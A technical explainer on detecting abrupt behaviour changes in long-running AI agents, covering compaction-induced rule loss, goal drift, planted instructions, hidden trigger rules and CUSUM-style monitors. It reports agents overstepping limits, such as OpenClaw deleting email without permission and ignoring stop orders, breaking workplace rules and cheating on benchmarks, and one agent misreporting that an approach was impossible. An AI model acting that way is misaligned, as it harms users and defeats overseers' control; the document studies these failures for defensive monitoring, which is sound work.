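# Detecting abrupt changes in an AI agent's behaviour partway through a long episode

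## What counts as a change of policy within an episode

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an instruction, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. People use agents to write software, answer customers and run experiments, often without checking each action. An agent can work well for a hundred actions and then start to behave differently, for example by dropping a rule it had followed or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A monitor for such changes is a separate program that follows the agent's work and raises an alarm when the behaviour departs from what the operator accepts. Its statistical methods come from industrial quality control, where inspectors in the 1950s needed to detect similar changes in production lines.

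Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training and determine this computation. Its activations are the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces while processing a particular text. The context is all the text the model can read at a given moment: the instruction, its own earlier output and the results of its actions. A step is one pass of the loop, comprising the model's output, its action and the result. An episode is one complete run, from first instruction to last action. Other sources may use these terms differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that "agent" has no agreed definition and counts any AI system with tools for taking actions.

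### How long episodes run

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks their progress with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

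A 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents typically work several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a 27-hour task may be an episode of a few hours. The 27-hour figure is also rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same holds for the newest tasks, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

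Everyday use is much shorter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and an episode can contain several. The longest one in a thousand turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent work without manually approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

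METR's typical long task is the repair of a complex system, where each repair exposes faults that make sense only given earlier attempts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. In a long task, the right action at step 300 can depend on what happened at step 40, so a definition of changed behaviour has to account for the earlier steps.

### The policy stays the same while the behaviour changes

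An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything in the context so far. Write it π(a | h), with a for an action and h for the context. At step t the agent draws an action aₜ from π(· | hₜ), the environment returns a result rₜ, and both join the context:

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

In an ordinary deployment, the agent's weights stay fixed throughout an episode. The policy π is therefore the same function at step 300 as at step 3, so in the strict sense it cannot change during the episode. When a user sees a change, they are seeing the difference between π(· | h₃) and π(· | h₃₀₀), the outputs of one function for two inputs.

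That difference on its own is no sign of trouble. An agent that has just read a file ought to do something other than read it again, so its action probabilities should move at almost every step. To call a movement a shift, one needs a second rule to compare with: a reference policy ρ(a | h), which gives the probabilities of acceptable behaviour in the same context. A common measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

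Dₜ = Σₐ π(a | hₜ) · log ( π(a | hₜ) / ρ(a | hₜ) )

Dₜ is zero when the two rules agree, and it grows as the agent favours actions that are improbable under ρ. Suppose an agent has just edited a program and can either test it or move on. If the reference and the agent both test with probability 0.95, Dₜ = 0. If the agent's probability of testing falls to 0.10, Dₜ rises to about 2.4 (with natural logarithms). A policy shift begins at step κ if Dₜ stays small before κ, jumps at κ and remains large. The name is loose, since π itself stays fixed and only the behaviour changes relative to ρ.

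*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of gap in conversations. The researchers compared the tested model's token probabilities at each turn with those of a reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received the user's original goal and the same history. In one part of the study, the tested models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers inserted a reminder of the goal at turns 4 and 7. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the estimated level at which the gap settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with the reminders. A few lines of extra context changed the model's behaviour without any change to its weights.

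The same study shows how much the gap depends on the choice of ρ. On a rewriting task, the larger Llama 3.1 70B settled at a gap of about 15, while GPT-4.1 measured against itself settled at about 0.7. Much of that difference may only reflect how differently the two companies' models phrase things. Dongre and colleagues therefore treat GPT-4.1 as a reference point rather than a definition of good behaviour. For a monitor, a sudden increase in the gap is more informative than the size of the gap.

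People can also disagree about whether an agent changed because they pick different references. Say a user writes at step 120 that the tests are broken and the agent should ignore them, and the agent stops testing. This is an abrupt and lasting shift if ρ reflects only the original instruction, but not if ρ also takes the new message into account. A claim that an agent changed is therefore incomplete unless it states the reference used.

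Few operators have a reference policy that yields probabilities. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a less demanding comparison, which reduces each completed interaction to a single score Zₜ and monitors the sequence of scores. In the simplest model, the scores follow a baseline distribution F₀, representing acceptable behaviour, before an unknown time κ and a different distribution F₁ after it. The paper is a position piece without experiments and is mostly about systems in service over many interactions, but the method also applies to the steps of one episode. It cannot detect a change that does not affect the score.

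Xie's notation also allows for a case that the fixed-weights argument leaves out. It gives the rule that produces the responses a time index, because the rule may depend on the sampling settings or the search system as well as on the model, and an operator can replace any of these. If a provider swaps the model halfway through an episode, π does change. The scores alone would not distinguish this from a change in behaviour under a fixed π.

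### Five patterns in one repository

For example, an agent might be told to tidy a code repository, the folder where a team keeps a program's source files. It must delete unused code, running the test suite after every edit, and then update the documentation. The monitor scores each edit by whether a test run follows it. The invented counts below show how many edits the agent followed with a test run in each of four blocks of ten.

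| Pattern | Edits 1–10 | Edits 11–20 | Edits 21–30 | Edits 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt lasting shift | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradual drift | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Single odd step | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Legitimate change of phase | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden conditional rule | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the abrupt shift, the agent is still deleting code at edit 21, but it stops testing and, with one exception, does not resume. Change-point tests (statistical tests for the moment at which a sequence changes) work best in this case because the change has a definite beginning and lasts long enough for evidence to accumulate.

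Drift ends in nearly the same place, but no single step marks where it began. A monitor may still raise an alarm, though a test that looks for a sudden jump will tend to be late. Drift can also stop before the agent becomes useless. Dongre and colleagues found that the gap to their reference levelled off in all three of the open-weight models they tested. The models were older and mostly small, and the conversations lasted around ten turns, so the result is weak evidence about an agent several hundred steps into a job.

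Most monitors for lasting change should ignore a single odd step, such as one skipped test run in an otherwise clean episode. This is a limitation, because a single step can do more harm than a lasting change. For example, an agent tidying files might delete a folder the team needs and then go back to tidying as before. Catching that kind of step requires a check on each dangerous action.

The operator asked for this change of phase. After edit 20 the unused code is gone and the agent turns to the documentation, which has no tests to run. The score still collapses, as would many other measures, such as the mix of commands or the length of the output. Only a baseline that allows for the second half of the instruction prevents an alarm in this episode.

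Now suppose the agent learned in training to stop testing once a file named RELEASE appears in the repository, and nobody knows about this rule. A colleague adds such a file after the twentieth edit. A monitor would be correct to judge the first twenty edits normal, but it could not detect the rule from them because the file was not there yet.

The abrupt shift, the change of phase and the hidden rule produce practically the same counts. More data of the same kind would not separate them, so the operator has to look at what the agent was working on and what had just entered its context. Even in principle, the hidden rule and the ordinary abrupt shift differ only in degree. With fixed weights, every shift happens because something in the context changed the outputs, so every shift is in a sense a conditional rule whose condition was met. A hidden rule has a narrow trigger that would produce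 the same behaviour in a fresh episode, whereas an ordinary shift may depend on all 200 earlier steps, or on an event such as compaction, in which software replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Both count as policy shifts if the stated baseline is an agent that tests its code.

### Onset, alarm and error rates

The onset is the step κ at which the change begins. The alarm time τ is the first step at which the monitor's running statistic crosses its threshold. The detection delay is τ − κ. If the agent stops testing at step 63 and the alarm sounds at step 70, the delay is seven steps, during which the agent keeps editing code without testing it.

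An alarm is false if it sounds before the onset of a shift or in an episode without one. The false-alarm budget is the share of acceptable episodes in which the operator tolerates an alarm. The detection rate is the share of episodes with a real shift in which the monitor raises an alarm. Neither number is very useful alone, because a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every shift. The detection rate should also be reported with the delay between onset and alarm, because an alarm on the last step of a long episode may count as a detection but come too late to prevent anything.

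Researchers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S_bad > S_good) + ½ · P(S_bad = S_good)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because it requires no threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to running one. For example, suppose a monitor scores 100 acceptable episodes and 20 with a shift. Ten of the acceptable episodes, perhaps those with a change of phase, score above all 20 bad ones, and the other 90 score below them. The AUROC is 0.90, but if only five false alarms are allowed per 100 acceptable episodes, the threshold must sit above every bad episode and the detection rate is zero. The AUROC also depends on whether the cases being ranked are steps or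 whole episodes, since the same monitor can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What a single step cannot show

Suppose that in acceptable episodes the agent skips the test run after one edit in twenty. One skipped run gives a reviewer no grounds for an alarm. Five in a row give more reason for concern, since the chance would be one in 3.2 million if edits were independent. The true chance is a good deal higher, because an agent that corrects five comments in succession has the same good reason to skip the tests each time. Xie therefore argues that with language models one should often test for a change in the distribution of the score given the past, because the simple model with one fixed F₀ does not account for what came before.

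The same action can mean different things depending on what came before it. Deleting a test file is reasonable cleanup if the agent removed the tested function ten steps earlier, but it hides a fault if the test has just failed.

Whoever builds the monitor therefore needs the whole record in order, and not everyone has it. When Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls from customers' own agents, it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it had to analyse each action in isolation. For Claude Code, its own product, it could follow the work from start to finish.

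A monitor with the full record can use the history in two ways. It can score each step in light of the earlier ones, which may be enough to catch the deleted test at once. The skipped test runs are harder to catch because each has a plausible excuse and only their number is suspicious, so the monitor also has to add up evidence across steps.

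## What makes an agent's behaviour change midway

Tests for sudden jumps tend to detect gradual drift late, so choosing a detector requires some idea of what causes changes and whether each cause produces a sudden or gradual one. Researchers have studied compaction most closely, and it is also the reported cause of a widely publicised incident.

### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw is an agent that users connect to their email, calendar and other accounts (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked hers to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog and describes a screenshot in which she told the agent to stop three times between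 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her report. Her account is plausible but leaves gaps. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which Yue said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one and had not figured that part out. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored three new orders to stop, unless the software never passed them to the model.

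Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but the user asked only for suggestions. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to carry on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the user's constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

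Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13 but did not eliminate them, probably because a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. A reminder then conflicts with a task description that already calls for deletion.

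### How many rules compaction removes

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took the standing instructions that developers had written for 20 agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress each set to half its length. They used Claude Code's compaction command and a prompt that asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round of compression, 53% of the safety rules survived. Each later round kept about two-thirds of what was left, so 10% remained after five rounds.

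This is a harsh test because five halvings leave about 3% of the text, and these texts consisted mostly of instructions. Much of a real agent's context is tool output that a summary can drop safely. But the short length of the summaries is not the only problem. Wang and colleagues placed a single constraint at the start of contexts of about 100,000 tokens, and the compactors they tested kept it 17% of the time on average. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one of their settings.

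In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user constraints from recordings of 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. The compaction summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The last two kinds matter most to someone building a monitor because they limit what the agent may do.

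Where a rule is placed also affects whether an agent still follows it after compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents the same rules through different channels and then compacted the context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. They did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which many frameworks do not compact.

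### When the behaviour changes

Chen uses the term "governance decay" for the rise in violations after compaction removes a rule. In the main experiment, an agent received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did some harmless work before receiving a request that would break the rule. With the full context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of episodes on average, and the two worst models did so in 59%. Three judge models then checked whether the rule had survived in 81 compacted episodes. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

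The violation rate depends on summary length, and Chen used very short summaries. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit tightened from 300 words to 15. The effect also appeared in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, where one model went from no violations to 65% over 20 episodes. The increase was far larger for company-specific rules (50 points) than for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number (6 points), so a test that uses only obviously harmful requests would miss most of the problem.

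The violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. This rate is an average over many episodes. In a single episode, one particular compaction removes a given rule from the context. If this happens at different times in different episodes, the average will look like gradual drift even when every individual change is abrupt.

The change in behaviour can still come long after the loss of the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in simulated workplace tasks with five models. It varied whether the agent's context kept the operator's limits and whether the software offered an action that would cross them. Each cell of the table gives the share of 300 episodes in which the agent did something unauthorised.

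| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept in context | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing from context | 0% | 55% |

Suppose a summary written at step 100 omits the limits on what an agent may do, and a command for deleting records first becomes available at step 180. For those 80 steps, the agent may behave exactly as it would with the limits in place, leaving a behaviour monitor nothing to detect. Someone reading the summary could find the omission at step 100.

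Ying and colleagues also tested whether compaction causes violations when the summary keeps the limits. In four task areas, the violation rate was 0% with either the full context or a summary that kept the limits, and 87% with a summary that omitted them. The researchers chose areas with high violation rates and deliberately left the limits out of the summaries, so the 87% doesn't estimate the rate in deployed agents. The comparison does show that shortening the context doesn't necessarily cause violations.

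Some effects of compaction are immediate. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to the same saved state at each of 590 compaction points and let it continue for up to five actions, either with the recent history intact or with the new summary. With the summary, the first action was blocked or failed in about 11 more runs per 100. Repeated tool calls rose less at the first action and more at the second. This is good evidence that the change begins abruptly, but five actions are too few to show whether it lasts, as a policy shift would, or is only a brief disruption.

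An agent can also abandon its plan without breaking any rules. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding session in which an agent chose an approach but, after its first compaction, built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers replayed the session from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept its direction in all 15 runs. With the usual model-written summary, it did so about half as often as with the researchers' own method, which preserves all of the agent's visible text. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizer could not read. The main experiments concern one session and a small model, but they show a change of plan that a checklist of rules would miss.

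### Task scores barely register the loss

Salle and colleagues tested whether agents that keep losing instructions do worse work. They used three benchmarks in which agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs or train small language models, and forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest setting, and at most about twice at the highest.

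The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, although the results on the training benchmark were too noisy to support a conclusion. But the paper-replication score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. The program-building task also came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, 0.92 of these rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth.

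Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The goal of a benchmark is fixed and the agent's work is on disk, so after compaction the agent can read its own files and continue. But a rule that appeared once in the first message exists nowhere else. An operator who monitors only whether the program passes its tests would therefore not notice when the rules disappear.

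The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, though, so missing rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the rule to go missing, since an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate it in its summary. Chen's and Ying's experiments are better evidence that a lost rule causes violations, because the researchers controlled whether the rule was present.

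### Pressure towards another goal

An agent can also depart from a goal that is still in its context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates "commitment drift", in which the goal is absent from later contexts, from "binding drift", in which the goal is present but the model no longer connects it to the right object. For example, an agent might edit a file despite having a rule against it in context, because it no longer links the rule to that file. Checking that the rule is still in the context would not detect this failure.

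Long conversations can pull a model out of its usual character, and agents face a similar pull towards goals that other people press on them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed for the other goal without ever ordering a change. The score compares φ, the share of the available budget that goes into stocks fitting the assigned goal, between a baseline run without pressure and the test run:

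drift = φ_baseline − φ_test (or 0 if the difference is negative)

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure gets a drift score of 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully removed most of the drift.

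A harder version told the agent to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a set size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted little even after 64. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, and at worst it failed to sell some of its old holdings. The other agents also drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

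An agent can fail by carrying on as before when its instructions call for a change at a certain step. A monitor can easily miss this failure. The gap between the agent and the reference policy jumps because the reference changes while the agent's behaviour stays the same, so a change-point test on the agent's actions would find no change. The monitor needs a score that accounts for the current phase of the task.

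To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were imitating the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

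The published curves rise gradually, but they cannot show whether any single agent drifted gradually, because the score is cumulative and the researchers averaged it over 20 runs. A cumulative score can make an abrupt shift look gradual. Suppose an agent has the same budget at every step and invests perfectly for 15 steps, then entirely wrongly for 15. Its cumulative score against a perfect baseline is 0.06 at step 16 and reaches 0.5 only at step 30.

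Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in the same simulation, using a score that reflects the current portfolio and can return to zero. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over an episode in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where the agent ranked patients in an emergency room, most models recovered from the same kind of handover. Inherited drift therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and even newer models may resist it better.

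The clearest evidence on whether behaviour changes gradually or abruptly comes from a test in which Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. This makes it more likely that smooth curves averaged across runs hide abrupt changes in individual runs. However, the instruction in this test also changed abruptly, so the result does not show that gradual pressure causes sudden changes.

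### The argument that drift settles

Dongre and colleagues, whose conversations levelled off at a stable distance from the reference model, propose an equation for how the gap D changes from turn to turn:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change in the gap, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g shrinks large gaps and lets small ones grow, the gap hovers around an equilibrium D*, where the expected change is zero. To estimate D*, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ. A negative b means large gaps tend to shrink, and the line crosses zero at D* = −a/b.

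In this model, the gap recovers after a single odd step but not after a lasting shift. Suppose each turn removes a fifth of the gap's distance to D*. If one strange reply raises the gap by 10, the excess falls to 8 after one turn and about 3 after five. A lasting loss of the goal would instead raise D* itself, so the gap would climb to a new level and stay there. If the theory holds, a monitor can take its baseline after the first few steps and look for a change in the gap's level.

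The evidence for a restoring pull is weaker than the equation makes it seem. Noisy measurements alone can also produce a negative b, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In such short conversations, a gap that has stopped growing is also hard to tell from one that is still growing slowly.

Even if drift settles in conversations, that result does not carry over to rules lost in compaction. In the conversations, the user's goal stayed available, so the model could return to it. Once a summary has dropped a rule, nothing in the context restates it, and later summaries start from the incomplete one, which is why Salle and colleagues saw the losses accumulate. A reminder from outside can still help, as it did in the conversations.

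### Planted instructions and swapped models

An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and some contain instructions meant to redirect it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Because the text arrives in a single tool result, the change can start with the next action and will probably be abrupt. The agent may also store the instruction in its memory and act on it much later. Software can log when each tool result arrives, but the log does not mark which result contains the instruction.

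The weights change only if a provider replaces the model during an episode. The nearest available evidence comes from the handovers in Menon's study, in which a different model continued from the same history. GPT-5.1 corrected the drift it inherited, which a monitor would register as an abrupt change for the better, while other models continued to drift. An operator who runs the model can log exactly when a swap happens, but a customer using a provider's service depends on the provider to report the version.

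### Which moments the operator can log

| Cause | Typical shape | Can the operator log the moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction drops a rule | Abrupt, but sometimes long after the compaction | Yes for the compaction, no for the later onset |
| Compaction obscures recent progress or a plan | Abrupt, often from the first action; duration uncertain | Yes |
| Repeated compaction | A series of steps that looks gradual in averages | Yes, each one |
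| Pressure towards another goal | Gradual in averages; unclear in single episodes | No single moment |
| Agent keeps its old goal when the task enters a new phase | Sudden gap to the reference, with no change in behaviour | Only if software can check when the phase ends |
| Agent takes over a drifted episode | Present from the handover | Yes |
| Planted instructions | Probably abrupt, sometimes delayed | Only the arrival of each tool result |
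| Provider swaps the model | Abrupt, for better or worse, or no visible change | Yes, if the provider reports it |

Compaction is the easiest cause to check because the software that performs it can record exactly when it happens, so no statistics are needed. The operator keeps a list of the rules outside the context, and after each compaction a program compares the summary with the list and restores whatever is missing. Zerhoudi and colleagues built such a check, which searches the summary for the prohibition in each rule and the thing it prohibits. It restored missing items 27 times in their tests. Chen's simpler method adds the full text of the rule back after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens, and it reduced violations to 0% in all seven models.

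The check covers only written rules, so it would not have saved the plan in Woolford and Suzuki's session. Wang's agent also still deleted email in 13 sessions after being given the rule again. A behaviour monitor is therefore still necessary, but it can also use the compaction log, for instance by requiring less evidence for an alarm in the steps after each compaction.

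## How a change-point test turns scores into an alarm

A behaviour monitor gives each step a score, and a change-point test decides when the scores have changed enough to justify an alarm. Suppose a program scores a step 1 if the agent makes a risky call, such as a command that deletes files, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that 5% of steps are risky during acceptable behaviour and 40% are risky after a shift. A single risky call is therefore only weak evidence of a shift.

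The Shewhart chart, one of the earliest tools of industrial quality control, compares only the latest score with a limit. If each call is scored 0 or 1, the chart would either raise an alarm at every risky call or never raise one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the chart loses information because it ignores past observations. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which is still the standard method.

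### Adding up the evidence

The evidence from each step is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the step's score after a shift divided by the probability of that score under the baseline. A risky step has a ratio of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and a safe step has a ratio of 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63. If steps are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. A risky step adds log 8 ≈ 2.08 to the evidence for a shift, and a safe step subtracts 0.46.

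A plain running total of these numbers would be a poor monitor. During acceptable behaviour it falls by 0.33 per step on average, so after a long quiet stretch it is far below zero. As *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) points out, the total must then climb back before it can signal anything. CUSUM avoids this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

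Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + log( p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ) ) ), with S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the score at step t, p₀ gives its probability under the baseline and p₁ its probability after a shift. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where Sₜ reaches a threshold h (a number here, not the context that h stood for earlier). With h = 4.6, six steps can be enough:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
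| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence | −0.46 | −0.46 | +2.08 | −0.46 | +2.08 | +2.08 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 2.08 | 1.62 | 3.70 | 5.78 |

Because of the reset, Sₜ equals the largest total over any unbroken run of steps ending at step t, or zero if every such total is negative. CUSUM therefore compares every possible onset and keeps the one that fits best, while storing only one number. It estimates the onset as the step after the last zero, which is step 3 here. This monitor raises an alarm when three risky calls occur with at most three safe steps among them, or four with at most eight.

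### False alarms and delay

If the steps are independent, an alarm threshold of h gives a mean time to a false alarm of at least e^h steps. For a threshold of 4.6, that is about 100 steps.

The delay depends on how fast evidence accumulates after the onset. The average gain per step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure used earlier for the gap between an agent and its reference policy. Here it compares the scores after the shift with the baseline scores:

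KL = Σₓ p₁(x) · log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ) = 0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.56

A sum that starts near zero and gains 0.56 per step needs about h/KL steps to reach the threshold.

| Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm | Threshold h | Approximate mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.6 | 8 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 9.2 | 17 steps |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed time, so making the guarantee a hundred times stricter only doubles the delay. A more informative score shortens the delay more directly, and one that carried twice the evidence per step would halve it at the same threshold.

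The guarantee is also loose. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that exact values generally require integral equations, but for a score of 0 or 1 a small set of linear equations is enough. With h = 4.6, these equations give a mean of just under nine steps to detect a shift and roughly 860 steps to a false alarm, far more than the guaranteed 100. Most of this gap arises because the evidence comes in large jumps, so the sum usually overshoots the threshold by a wide margin.

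Page designed CUSUM without a proof that it was the best method available. According to *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026), the statistician Lorden set out the worst-case measure of delay in 1971, and another, Moustakides, proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by that measure. The measure takes the worst case over both the time of the onset and the scores before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that no procedure minimises the delay for every onset at once, so a stronger result is impossible.

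Most operators need to limit the share of episodes with a false alarm, rather than the mean time between false alarms, and a long episode gives the monitor many chances to raise one. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) calculates that for texts of about 120 tokens, limiting false alarms to 1% of texts requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 per token.

By the same theory, the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/e^h. To keep that chance to 5% over an episode of 300 steps, e^h must be 6,000, so h is 8.7 and the mean delay is about 16 steps. Longer episodes need a higher threshold, which lengthens the delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that the delay of any detector must grow with the logarithm of the episode's length if the chance of a false alarm stays fixed. Because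 these formulas assume that p₀ is known exactly, operators usually set the threshold from sample episodes instead.

### Summing over every possible onset

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same likelihood ratios as CUSUM, but it adds up the evidence for all possible onsets instead of keeping only the largest. Its statistic is also easy to update:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) · p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ), with R₀ = 0

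For the six scores in the table, the statistic is 0.6, 1.0, 16, 11, 95 and 769. With a threshold of 100, the alarm again comes at step 6, although the statistic nearly reached the threshold at step 5.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure also gives a short proof of CUSUM's guarantee. During acceptable behaviour, the likelihood ratio averages 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.63 = 1. Each update adds 1 to R and then multiplies the result by the likelihood ratio, so R grows by 1 per step on average and Rₜ − t has a mean of zero. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* uses this fact to approximate the mean time to a false alarm. The mean is still zero at the moment of the alarm, so the average alarm time equals the average value of R at that moment, which is at least the threshold. CUSUM uses the largest of the positive numbers that Shiryaev–Roberts adds together, so with a matching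 threshold it cannot raise an alarm earlier, and its mean time to a false alarm is also at least that threshold.

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts differ little in practice. CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's worst-case measure of detection delay, while Shiryaev–Roberts is very nearly optimal under a less pessimistic measure that averages over the scores before the onset.

### Computing the probability of a shift

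An operator may prefer a probability to a sum with no natural scale. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian method assumes that a shift has some chance H of starting at each step. If p is the current probability that a shift has already happened and L is the new likelihood ratio, the update has two parts:

q = p + (1 − p) · H
new p = q · L / ( q · L + 1 − q )

With H = 1%, the six scores raise the probability of a shift to 14% after step 3, 50% after step 5 and 89% after step 6. With H = 0.1%, the same scores raise it to only 44% after step 6. If H is correct, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm. However, few operators know how often their agents shift, and a wrong H makes the probability misleading.

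H is useful because the operator can change it from step to step, for instance when the software logs a compaction. Suppose compaction happens just before step 3 and the operator raises H to 20% for that step. The probability then reaches 92% at step 5, so a monitor with an 85% threshold would sound the alarm one step earlier than if H had stayed the same.

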